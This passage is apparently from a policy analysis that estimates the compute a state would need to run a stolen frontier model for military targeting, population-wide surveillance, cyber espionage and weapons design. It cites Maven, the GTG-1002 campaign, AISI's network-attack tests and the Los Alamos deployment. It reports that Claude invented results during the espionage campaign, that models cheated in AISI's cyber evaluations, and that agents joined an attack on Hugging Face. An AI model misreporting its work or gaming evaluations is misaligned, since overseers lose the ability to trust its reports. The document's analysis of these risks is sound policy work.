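| Erdős attempt at $300 | about 9,000 | 380 | 1,700 | 17,000 |
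| Ord's extreme multiple | 100,000 | 35 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Bun translation | 5 million | 0.7 | 3 | 30 |

The high and low cases are far apart because they rest on different assumptions about profit. If Fable 5 needed no more computing than V4-Pro, the whole Bun translation would have used about ten server-days, less than one server running for the 11 days. Renting that much hardware would cost under $4,000, but the bill was $165,000. Either developers charge dozens of times what the chips cost them, or their best models need much more computing than V4-Pro. Both are probably true to some extent, which is why there is a middle case.

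The low case is not a strict minimum. OpenAI probably uses newer chips that do more work per dollar than those a thief could get, and its engineers have more experience with the model.

On these figures, a small fleet would take between a day and two months to repeat all of Epoch's attempts, and about 13 days in the middle case. A patient government could wait even the full two months.

### Which uses remain low-volume

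When a task takes as much compute as 100 chat replies, most work that people have to read is still low-volume. Even in the low case, the fleet would produce 35,000 answers a month. At 300 words each, that is more than the twenty reviewers in the office described earlier could read. A shortage of chips would not noticeably limit a staff of specialists asking their own questions.

Automatic processing is different because nobody has to read most of the output. An intelligence service that wanted this much reasoning about each of ten million messages a month would need ten small fleets in the high case, 50 in the middle case and nearly 300 in the low case. One fleet would be enough if the service first sorted the messages with a model that uses less compute and saved the long reasoning for a few thousand of them. However, it would then miss whatever the sorting model overlooked.

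If each task uses as much computation as 10,000 chat replies, capacity could limit how many questions even a small group of specialists can ask. Thirty weapons designers who each asked five such questions a week would need about 650 attempts a month. The middle case allows enough attempts to try each question two or three times, but the low case doesn't allow one attempt at each. The designers could ration their questions, and might not lose much on the most important ones. Extra attempts helped very little with most of the Erdős problems, and there is no obvious reason they would help more with a weapons question that Astra, or a model like it, couldn't answer.

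The mathematics and software cases may also make heavy inference look more useful than it would be elsewhere. Ord notes that it helps most when solutions can be verified objectively. Lean made this possible for the mathematics and Bun's test suite for the software, so the agents could discard bad work without asking a person. A designer who has to test each answer by experiment cannot use thousands of attempts in the same way.

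Where software can check the results, the limit is more likely to be chips than human reviewers, though this depends on how many separate problems the state has. After $220,000 of spending, Astra had little left to gain from a fixed list of 68 conjectures. A government has many more old programs than that, and each one that agents repair or translate is useful in its own right. In the middle case, a small fleet could complete about three projects the size of Bun each month. That would be plenty for a secret unit with one important program to build, but a ministry with a thousand programs of that size to replace would need almost 28 years.

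## Intelligence targeting: the Maven system, and targeted against bulk analysis

An intelligence service can use a stolen model for targeted analysis, which means studying a few people, military units or sites closely, or for bulk analysis, which means going through everything the service has collected on a whole population. Bulk analysis can take many thousands of times as much computing.

The best public evidence on targeting comes from the United States, whose military used the Maven system on a large scale in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

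### What Maven does

The Maven Smart System is a platform that Palantir develops for the US military. It combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps for commanders and analysts (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the most detailed account of how soldiers use Maven. Her team interviewed members of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and the officials and contractors who worked with it on Maven. In the corps' exercises, object-recognition software picked out images for analysts to review. Maven then passed each strike request up the chain of command and on to a firing unit. Analysts could also store their damage assessments in it.

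Probasco reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq War cell with more than 2,000. It did so in exercises against practice targets, and Probasco doesn't say how the two cells compared in accuracy. Much of the reduction in staff probably came from improvements simpler than AI. Without Maven, Army staff who coordinate fire had no easy access to satellite images and handled requests by hand. The AI she describes is computer vision, so a stolen language model would not by itself let a state cut staff as much.

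Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to strike a target. If all 20 people in the cell were making decisions, each would have 72 seconds per target.

Maven has since spread far beyond one corps. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

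### Language models in the Iran campaign

Officials have confirmed that language models run inside Maven but have said little about what the models do there. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools had cut some work from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. He did not name any system (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*). In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that Maven had moved from Anthropic's Claude to other models "months ago". He said its users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better and found xAI's Grok faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

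Nearly all the detail about targeting comes from unnamed sources. According to Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), two of them told the Washington Post that Maven and Claude together had proposed hundreds of targets, provided their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The New York Times (2026) described a smaller role for Claude, reporting that it works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

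Analysts used Maven to look through satellite images and drone footage, according to the BBC's sources, cited in TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*. The sources said the data then went to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. This is compatible with the New York Times account. The Post's sources were describing the combined system, so it is unclear whether the language model had any part in producing the coordinates.

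The sources also disagree about when the Pentagon stopped using Claude. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 5 October an official told the BBC that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. However, several people said that staff had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, according to the BBC report, which MyJoyOnline republished as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. That is hard to reconcile with Michael's statement that all the Maven work had moved months earlier.

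Whichever account is right, Maven apparently kept working when the Pentagon changed the model inside it, which suggests that no single model is essential for the job. But all the replacements Michael named were leading American models, so we can't infer from the switch whether a free open-weight model would have done as well.

Summaries are a better-documented use than target selection. An official at US Transportation Command said one tool in Maven gave the commander a summary of the previous 24 hours in about 15 seconds, a job that used to take four or five people hours to do. His team built about 33 such tools in the first two weeks of the war, and roughly half are still in use. According to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, nobody has independently verified these figures. A daily summary for one commander takes very little computing.

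### A file on one target

Suppose an analyst has a file of 5,000 documents on one military unit, each 1,000 tokens long, for a total of five million tokens. In LMSYS's measurements, a server with weak H20 chips running DeepSeek's V4-Pro could read up to 8,450 tokens a second or write about 4,670. At that speed, it could read the file in ten minutes. Writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning about each document would take another 18 minutes.

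A stolen frontier model might need five times as much computing per token as V4-Pro, as in the middle case used earlier for mathematics and software. The whole job would then take one server about two hours and twenty minutes. Ten servers could process roughly 100 such files a day, or 500 at V4-Pro's speed. Few intelligence offices could collect 5,000 useful documents on each of 100 new targets every day, let alone act on the results.

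Follow-up questions from a small staff would add little to the computing load. If 20 people each asked 100 questions a day, at 20,000 tokens of reasoning per question, answering them would use about a tenth of one server's daily output.

A service as widely used as Maven would need many more servers. If 100,000 users each asked 20 such questions a day, they would need about 100 servers at V4-Pro's speed and 500 in the middle case. This may be part of why Mazol called computing "one of our biggest challenges", though he was also talking about training on classified data, which the Pentagon can't do in commercial data centres, and about putting chips near the fighting. A thief that gave the stolen model only to its best targeting staff would need far fewer servers.

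Terrill reports that officials say Maven handles about six million pages of text a day. At 500 tokens a page, that is three billion tokens a day. Four servers could process all of it at V4-Pro's speed, and 21 could in the middle case. Officials have not said how much of this text a language model processes, but the total is surprisingly small for a military at war.

### Everything a population writes

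Bulk analysis was an issue in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. A source told Axios that the Pentagon's last offer would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of data on Americans, including their locations, web browsing and financial records bought from data brokers (Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026)). A state with stolen weights would not need the developer's permission for such analysis.

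If 100 million people each send 50 messages a day, with 30 tokens in each message, they write 150 billion tokens a day. Reading all of it once would take 205 servers at V4-Pro's speed, or about 1,030 in the middle case. This is far more than a small fleet, but well within the means of a large company. DeepSeek's chat service processed more than 150 billion tokens of new text on the day for which DeepSeek reported figures.

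Reasoning about the messages takes much more computing than reading them. If the model wrote 1,000 tokens about each of the five billion messages, it would write five trillion tokens a day. That would take 12,400 servers, or 99,000 chips, at V4-Pro's speed, and about half a million chips in the middle case. For comparison, Huawei will reportedly make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026 (Bresnick, 2026, *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*). The job would still take about 3,900 servers at the speed of DeepSeek's own writing servers, which ran a smaller model on better chips.

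An intelligence service would first sort the messages with a small model that needs little compute, rather than run the frontier model on all of them, because most messages are about everyday matters.

### Filtering

The computation per token grows roughly with the number of parameters each token uses. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion, so a model with one billion does about a thirty-seventh as much arithmetic. V3 would need about 54 of DeepSeek's reading servers to read the 150 billion tokens, while the small model would need only one or two, or perhaps ten servers with weak chips like the H20. The service could train such a model itself or download one, so this step would not require a stolen model.

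The stolen model would then examine the messages the filter selected. Reasoning about one message in 10,000 would take just over one server at V4-Pro's speed, or about six in the middle case. Reasoning about one in 1,000 would take 12 servers at V4-Pro's speed, or 62 in the middle case. Whether a small fleet is enough therefore depends largely on how many messages the filter lets through.

Even a filter with a low error rate produces many false alarms in a large population. Suppose 10,000 of the 100 million people are of real interest. A filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would select 9,000 of the right people and about a million of the wrong ones. If an analyst could check each name in five minutes, the service would need about 10,500 analysts to check them all in a day.

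A better model could help a great deal here by doing work that analysts would otherwise do. It could read a day's messages from each of the million people and write 2,000 tokens of reasoning about each person, using about seven servers at V4-Pro's speed or 35 in the middle case. If it had the same error rates as the filter, about 18,000 names would remain, and fewer than 200 analysts could check them.

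These numbers are probably too favourable, because they assume that the two models make unrelated mistakes, and a joke about a bomb might fool both. The two steps together would also miss 1,900 of the 10,000 people, and those who wrote carefully would be especially likely to be missed. A service with several hundred servers could give every message to the best model and miss fewer of them. Chip controls would therefore still cause the service to miss more people, but would not deny it the whole capability.

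### Speech, video and stored records

The service has to transcribe speech before the model can read it. If each of the 100 million people talks on the phone for ten minutes a day, at 200 tokens a minute, the transcripts come to 200 billion tokens a day. The stolen model would need about 270 servers to read them. Transcription would take another 170 or so if one chip can process 500 hours of speech in an hour, but that speed is only a guess.

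Video takes much more computation. If a model converts each frame into 250 tokens and processes one frame a second, one camera produces 21.6 million tokens a day, and a server can handle only 34 cameras. A state with 100,000 cameras would need about 3,000 servers.

Here too, software that needs less computing power can do most of the analysis. If computer vision selected one frame in a thousand for the language model, three servers would be enough for all 100,000 cameras. Bresnick similarly says that the Chinese military needs advanced chips to run language models and combine data from many sensors, but does not necessarily need them for several uses of computer vision.

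| Task | Tokens a day | Servers at V4-Pro's speed | Servers in the middle case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and reason about one file of 5,000 documents | 10 million | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Reason about one message in 10,000 | 500 million | 1.2 | 6 |
| Read six million pages | 3 billion | 4 | 21 |
| Read every message | 150 billion | 205 | 1,030 |
| Read transcripts of every call | 200 billion | 270 | 1,370 |
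| Watch 100,000 cameras | 2.2 trillion | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| Reason about every message | 5 trillion | 12,400 | 62,000 |

Ten servers can be enough for bulk analysis of a stored collection, because it doesn't keep growing as daily traffic does and the thief is probably not in a hurry. Suppose a state has stolen 20 million personnel records from another government, at 5,000 tokens each. Ten servers could read all 100 billion tokens in two weeks at V4-Pro's speed, or in about ten weeks in the middle case.

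### Sensors, access and checking

A model can analyse only what the service has collected. A government can order its own phone companies to hand over messages, but it can't order foreign ones to, and end-to-end encryption hides the text even from the company that carries it. Targeting abroad also requires recent pictures of the right places. Maven could draw on US military and commercial satellites, and stealing a language model would not give a thief access to them.

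Connecting the data takes years of work. Probasco counted at least 21 software and AI companies that helped build the 18th Airborne's version of Maven. They improved it in 90-day cycles, with soldiers testing each version. When the weather changed, the image-recognition software got worse, and the soldiers had to go back to the developers to improve it. Lauren Kahn of CSET, a former Pentagon official, told the BBC that the slow removal of Claude showed these tools are "not just plug and play". A thief would face similar difficulties integrating a stolen model into its own systems.

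Analysts also need time to check the output. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told the Washington Post that AI lets the military prepare targets at machine speed but "gets it wrong", and that humans must check its output. David Leslie, an ethicist at Queen Mary University of London, worries that people may feel detached from a decision to strike when a machine has done the analysis behind it. Both comments appear in The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*.

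Officials have given many figures for Maven's speed but apparently none for how often its suggestions were wrong. Public evidence of its accuracy comes mostly from one disaster.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, US missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN-backed fact-finding mission says the strike killed more than 150 people. The Pentagon has not published its full investigation, although Cooper said in May that it was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). The account below therefore relies largely on unnamed officials.

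The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and US databases still listed it as a military site. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, stresses that there is no evidence that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. A letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026) describes the initial targets as coming from preselected lists, so the error may have predated any use of a model.

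AI may still have contributed. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. They also said the order for an overwhelming first assault had left less time to finalise the targets. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Since the strike, the company has built tools to look for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

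This sort of checking is a good use for a language model, and it would not take many chips. The US hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A small fleet could read and reason about 5,000 documents on each target in about two days at V4-Pro's speed, or ten days in the middle case. This would have helped at Minab only if the file had included the 2019 note or recent images, and if someone had acted on the warning. Three sources told CNN that the target-development platform already contained alerts about old intelligence, and that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to verify it again (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)).

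### Targets and strikes

Commanders can use only as many targets as their forces can hit. The US carried out more than 13,500 strikes and 10,200 flights in 38 days, according to *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper before the House Committee on Armed Services* (Cooper, 2026). That is about 355 strikes a day. Studying a new 5,000-document file for each strike would have taken seven servers at V4-Pro's speed, or 34 in the middle case.

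Real demand was probably much lower, because many strikes hit related sites and staff had prepared the first lists in advance. Most states that might steal a model could not sustain anything like 355 strikes a day. Worthwhile targets can also run out. On the twelfth day of the campaign, Trump reportedly said there was "practically nothing left to target", though the strikes continued for almost four more weeks.

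## Elite cyber units: the GTG-1002 campaign and tests of Claude Mythos Preview

A state's best hackers also tend to work on a short list of targets, and one good break-in can justify months of effort. Cyber operations therefore look like a natural low-volume use of a stolen model. The best-documented case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered on its own service in 2025. UK government tests give figures for the number of tokens such work takes.

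### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that they got into "a handful" of them.

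Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People picked the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each operation, such as whether to go from studying a network to attacking it, and which data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and the operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes.

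Claude also often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results, claiming to have login details that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, thinks the same work would otherwise have taken about ten people. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, he says people built the software framework that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part. A thief running stolen weights would need a similar framework and people able to build it. The hackers also seem to have passed their access to other teams for longer operations, so the campaign probably depended on more people than those who worked with Claude.

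### Criticism of Anthropic's account

The day after publishing its summary, Anthropic corrected the speed it had reported for the attack, from thousands of requests per second to thousands in total at the peak, often several per second. The correction makes a large difference to estimates of how many servers the hackers used.

Outside experts complained mostly about missing evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same hackers have attacked them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately with its partners. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but wrote that outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had sped up or how often people had to step in.

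Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, suggests that Claude's invented results may explain why so few of the 30 attacks succeeded. That is possible, but nobody knows how many of these targets a human team would have breached. An intelligence service might also be satisfied with a handful of successes if they included the right organisations.

After a US senator responded to the news, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", The Stack reported. LeCun worked for a competitor of Anthropic, which had its own interest in the story. The criticism is a good reason to treat the 80–90% figure as a rough estimate by an interested party, but it casts much less doubt on whether the break-ins happened.

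Klein cited several reasons for blaming China, including overlaps with earlier Chinese operations and targets that fitted the aims of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also worked from nine to six, took weekends off, and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday.

### Hosted models and private copies

The GTG-1002 hackers used Claude on Anthropic's own service, so they needed neither stolen weights nor chips. In LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies*, Feike Hacquebord of the security company TrendAI says that access to advanced models is what matters to state-backed attackers, and that they can get it without owning a model.

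Later cases fit this pattern. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, according to CyberScoop. Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) relays a December 2026 New York Times report that US officials suspected China-linked hackers of using an AI tool called Artex to breach several US agencies, including networks used by the CIA and FBI. The account involves no stolen model. Beijing denies such allegations.

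Because the hackers used Anthropic's service, the company could monitor them. After detecting GTG-1002, Anthropic spent ten days tracing the campaign, banning accounts and warning the affected organisations.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use Claude when they could build something in-house. She suggested to CyberScoop that they wanted the US government to notice. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better at the job than anything they could run privately. If so, a stolen copy would be valuable to them because they could use the best model in secret. The advantage might be short-lived, since AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimates that recent open-weight models are only four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks.

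### A simulated network with 32 steps

AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test whether a model can carry out a long attack by itself. A full attack has 32 steps, from first exploration to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

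AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, a difference of that size could easily be luck. But the newer version also finished a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished that network before, so a thief who had copied the earlier version would probably have missed a real improvement. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports both results.

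Each attempt had a budget of up to 100 million tokens, and success depended heavily on that budget. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model could finish "The Last Ones" with less than 30 million. On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time from roughly two hours of expert work to 14 hours. Mythos Preview was still improving on the network at 100 million tokens, so the tests did not find the point where extra tokens stop helping.

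Each further gain does cost more. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a little over five points per doubling. If the trend continued, 500 million tokens would raise the success rate to about 48%. A state might be willing to pay ten times as much for those 18 points if the target were a rival's defence ministry.

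These networks were much easier to attack than a well-defended one. They were small, with no defensive software and nobody on duty to notice an attack. The model started with access to them and faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It has also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which may have inflated some scores.

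The lack of alarms matters especially when estimating the value of extra chips. If each attempt has a 60% chance of success and the attempts are independent, three attempts give a 94% chance of at least one success. On a real network, the first failure may alert the defenders and ruin the next two attempts. More computing can still help the model think harder before each step. But AISI's tests are consistent with Ord's claim that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, and an intruder often can't check whether anyone has noticed it.

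### The campaign in server-days

Most of a 100-million-token budget is probably text that the agent rereads. If the mix of tokens resembles that of the Bun software project, an attempt involves about 7.5 million new input tokens, 92 million reread from the cache and 900,000 written. One server would need about 18 minutes for this at V4-Pro's speed, if rereading takes no time. It would need three hours in the middle case used earlier, and about 13 hours in the low case, which assumes that the developer's price includes no profit.

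These estimates may be too high. At the prices Sumner paid for the Bun project, 50 million tokens would cost about $105. AISI's runs capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, though they used older models and many presumably ended early.

Anthropic hasn't published a token count for GTG-1002, so its size can only be estimated from other figures. AISI found that an agent uses millions of tokens on work that takes a human expert an hour, and billions on work that takes a week. If each of the 30 targets took one billion tokens, or about a week of expert work, the campaign would have used 30 billion tokens and replaced 30 weeks of expert work, which is three weeks for Klein's team of ten.

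| Task | Tokens | Server-days at V4-Pro's speed | Middle case | No profit in the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt at AISI's network | 100 million | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Campaign against 30 targets | 30 billion | 4 | 38 | 160 |
| One attempt at each of 10,000 networks | 1 trillion | 125 | 1,250 | 5,500 |

Ten servers could run the whole campaign in less than half a day at V4-Pro's speed, about four days in the middle case, or 16 days at the highest estimate. Even if each target took ten times as many tokens, the middle case would take less than six weeks, which is not long for an espionage operation.

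If Claude received three requests a second at the campaign's peak, each containing 50,000 tokens, mostly reread, keeping up would take roughly two servers at V4-Pro's speed and 16 in the middle case. A thief with ten servers might have had to work a little more slowly. Anthropic's original claim, since corrected, was at least a thousand requests a second. That rate would take about 5,400 servers in the middle case, which would have made this campaign look like evidence that cyber operations need a large data centre.

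Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. A small fleet could run nearly 600 sessions at V4-Pro's speed, slightly fewer than took part in the attack.

### A few targets or thousands

A unit using a small fleet against a short list of important targets is likely to run out of operator time before it runs out of computing. In Anthropic's two examples, Claude worked roughly 20 to 30 times as long as the operator. Anthropic's estimate that people did 10–20% of the work implies a lower ratio, between four and nine. If one operator could handle ten targets at a time, a unit of 20 operators could handle 200. At a billion tokens per target, ten servers would get through all 200 in 25 days in the middle case. Few elite units are likely to have 200 new targets every month that deserve this much care.

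Such a unit may also prefer to go slowly, because making a thousand requests a minute does little for someone who wants to stay hidden in a network for a year. Chinese state groups mainly want long-term, hidden access to government and infrastructure networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations*. The AI attack tools now in circulation are poorly suited to that. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google's analysts found these tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch.

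At the same ratio, a service with a thousand trained operators could handle 10,000 targets, but ten servers would take more than three years to process them in the middle case. China might have the people for this. Dakota Cary of the security company SentinelOne told Infosecurity Magazine that China had spent a decade improving its hacker training. Many experts believe China is already breaking into critical networks so that it could disrupt services in a war. Breaking into every important port and power company in a rival country would mean a long list of targets, each needing some care, so the number of chips could severely limit that work.

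In mass exploitation, attackers target as many systems as possible, with little regard for which ones. They often don't need human approval, so more servers can lead directly to more victims. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a group of agents used by one criminal. Google also found a server where agents looked for flaws in popular web applications, wrote attacks and launched them with no person involved.

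If each network took 100 million tokens, attacking 10,000 networks would take ten servers about four months in the middle case, and a thousand servers little more than a day. Easy targets probably take far fewer tokens. They also need less skill, so a free open-weight model may do nearly as well as a stolen one. A shortage of chips therefore limits mass exploitation more than any other kind of hacking, but mass exploitation probably also benefits least from stealing the best model.

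Some attackers steal computing power as well. Mandiant, Google's incident response company, handled cases in which attackers broke into cloud accounts and used the victims' AI quotas. Charges in some cases passed $100,000 in a day, and the worst totals reached $1 million. At the Bun project's prices, $100,000 buys about 47 billion tokens, more than the 30 billion estimated for GTG-1002. Export controls don't prevent this kind of theft, but cloud companies can stop it, and in one case the stolen accounts were cut off after about 24 hours.

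### Whether defenders can repair flaws first

Defenders can use the same models to look for flaws in their own systems. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Willison (2026) quotes Drew Breunig's conclusion from the Mythos Preview tests that making a system secure now requires using more tokens to find its flaws than attackers will use to exploit them. If this is right, it supports chip controls even against low-volume operations, because software companies with thousands of servers would usually find each flaw before a thief with ten.

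AISI has tried this on a small scale, using several frontier models over two weeks to search a test version of its own research platform for security problems. It reports finding and fixing several real ones, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. But AISI's staff controlled the platform and could change it when they liked. Most organisations depend on software that someone else has to repair, and then have to install the repair themselves.

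Suppose a software company has 100 times as much computing power as the thief and finds a flaw in one day that would take the thief 100 days. The company publishes a patch a week later, and the last customers install it on day 31. If the thief learns nothing from the patch, every customer is safe from the flaw more than two months before the thief would have found it.

Attackers can also learn from a published repair that there is a flaw and roughly where it is. The agents Google discovered turned newly released repairs into working attacks. If the thief can do this in a day, the slowest customers are exposed for about three weeks, from day 9 to day 31. Those three weeks would be no shorter if the company had found the flaw in an hour instead of a day. More computing would help only if it sped up testing and installation, and a hospital may still have to wait for a convenient time to switch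 off its machines.

AI also creates extra work for defenders. After fixes for two flaws in the programming language PHP came out on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed attacks that did not work appeared online, and security staff had to check each one. Google found that the number of disclosed flaws and attacks had nearly doubled between January and August. Attacks on flaws with no available fix rose to 22 in August, from an average of eight a month in 2025.

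CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* calls for every business that uses software to strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months, with the US government helping to decide which flaws to fix first. That would be fast for such a large job, but a small fleet might need only four days for a campaign like GTG-1002. Having more chips should help defenders most with flaws that are still secret, in software that its maker can update quickly. A thief with few servers can look for organisations that are slow to install fixes, and needs to find only one that holds something worth stealing.

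## Advice to weapons designers: OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

Weapons design also depends on a small number of people. A state might let only a few dozen senior designers use a stolen model. No state is publicly known to have used stolen weights this way, but Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, uses a model legally in a very similar way. OpenAI installed one of its reasoning models there in 2025, and the laboratory runs it on a closed network alongside secret data.

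### What OpenAI installed

The United States has three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, all under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put an o-series model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that scientists from all three share, according to its *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025). Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* describes how an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed guards, brought the model's weights to the laboratory that May in locked metal briefcases. In August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model, on a classified network.

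Venado has 2,560 Nvidia chips suited to AI, the equivalent of 320 eight-chip servers or 32 small fleets. (Vox gives 3,480, which seems to include 920 ordinary processors.) Los Alamos and OpenAI did not say in their announcements how many chips run o3, how many people use it or how many tokens they use. Venado's total is therefore only an upper limit on the number of chips running o3, and probably well above the actual number, because Venado also runs physical simulations.

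Staff use the model from their desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was immediately overwhelming and that he was surprised how fast people came to depend on the model. The scientists evidently find it useful, but it may be improving their science or just reducing tedious work.

### From nuclear security to weapons design

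At first OpenAI described the nuclear part of the work as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. It promised to review the uses selectively and to have researchers with security clearances advise on AI safety. In August 2025 Los Alamos also gave fairly cautious examples, such as studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats.

Officials have since talked more openly about design. In *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, Williams (2026) writes as head of the NNSA that the government will use its Genesis Mission to improve warhead designs and speed up production. The mission connects the national laboratories' supercomputers and data with AI. *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026), a Los Alamos National Laboratory fact sheet, states a similarly broad aim of speeding up every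 phase of weapons design, experiment and production.

So far these are mostly plans. Los Alamos credits Venado with breakthroughs in materials science, disease treatment and the resilience of power grids, but those breakthroughs date from the machine's first year, mostly before o3 arrived. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) mentions the Venado deployment but gives no results from it. Much of the work is secret, so the lack of published results is weak evidence that the model hasn't helped.

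### The Aires Tide test vehicle

Published figures are available for one project, Aires Tide, a test vehicle that measures the conditions a nuclear weapon would meet on the way to its target. It is not a weapon, and the laboratories built it to demonstrate a method rather than for production. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* reports that researchers designed, built and tested several versions in five months, from October 2025 to March 2026, work that would normally take about two years.

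NNSA (2026) claims that the laboratories developed the vehicle "15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing". Five months instead of two years is only about five times faster. The NNSA may have been comparing something narrower, but it doesn't explain the figure.

Neither the NNSA's nor Sandia's announcement names the AI model. Williams calls it a frontier commercial model, which a company licensed to government laboratories. SIGNAL Media's trade magazine article *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* lists "OpenAI Version 3", presumably o3, among the project's tools.

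Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, told SIGNAL Media that his team connected the AI to the team's simulation software. An engineer could then ask for a part that met certain requirements, and the AI would run simulations, compare the results and present several options. Previously, engineers spent most of their time setting up these runs themselves.

No one can tell how much of the saving came from the AI. The laboratories also used 3D printing, which produced the vehicle's whole body in less than six days. No team built the same vehicle without the model, so the laboratories could compare the project only with their experience of earlier ones. Aires Tide was also the flagship demonstration of a White House programme, and probably got more attention from managers than most test vehicles do.

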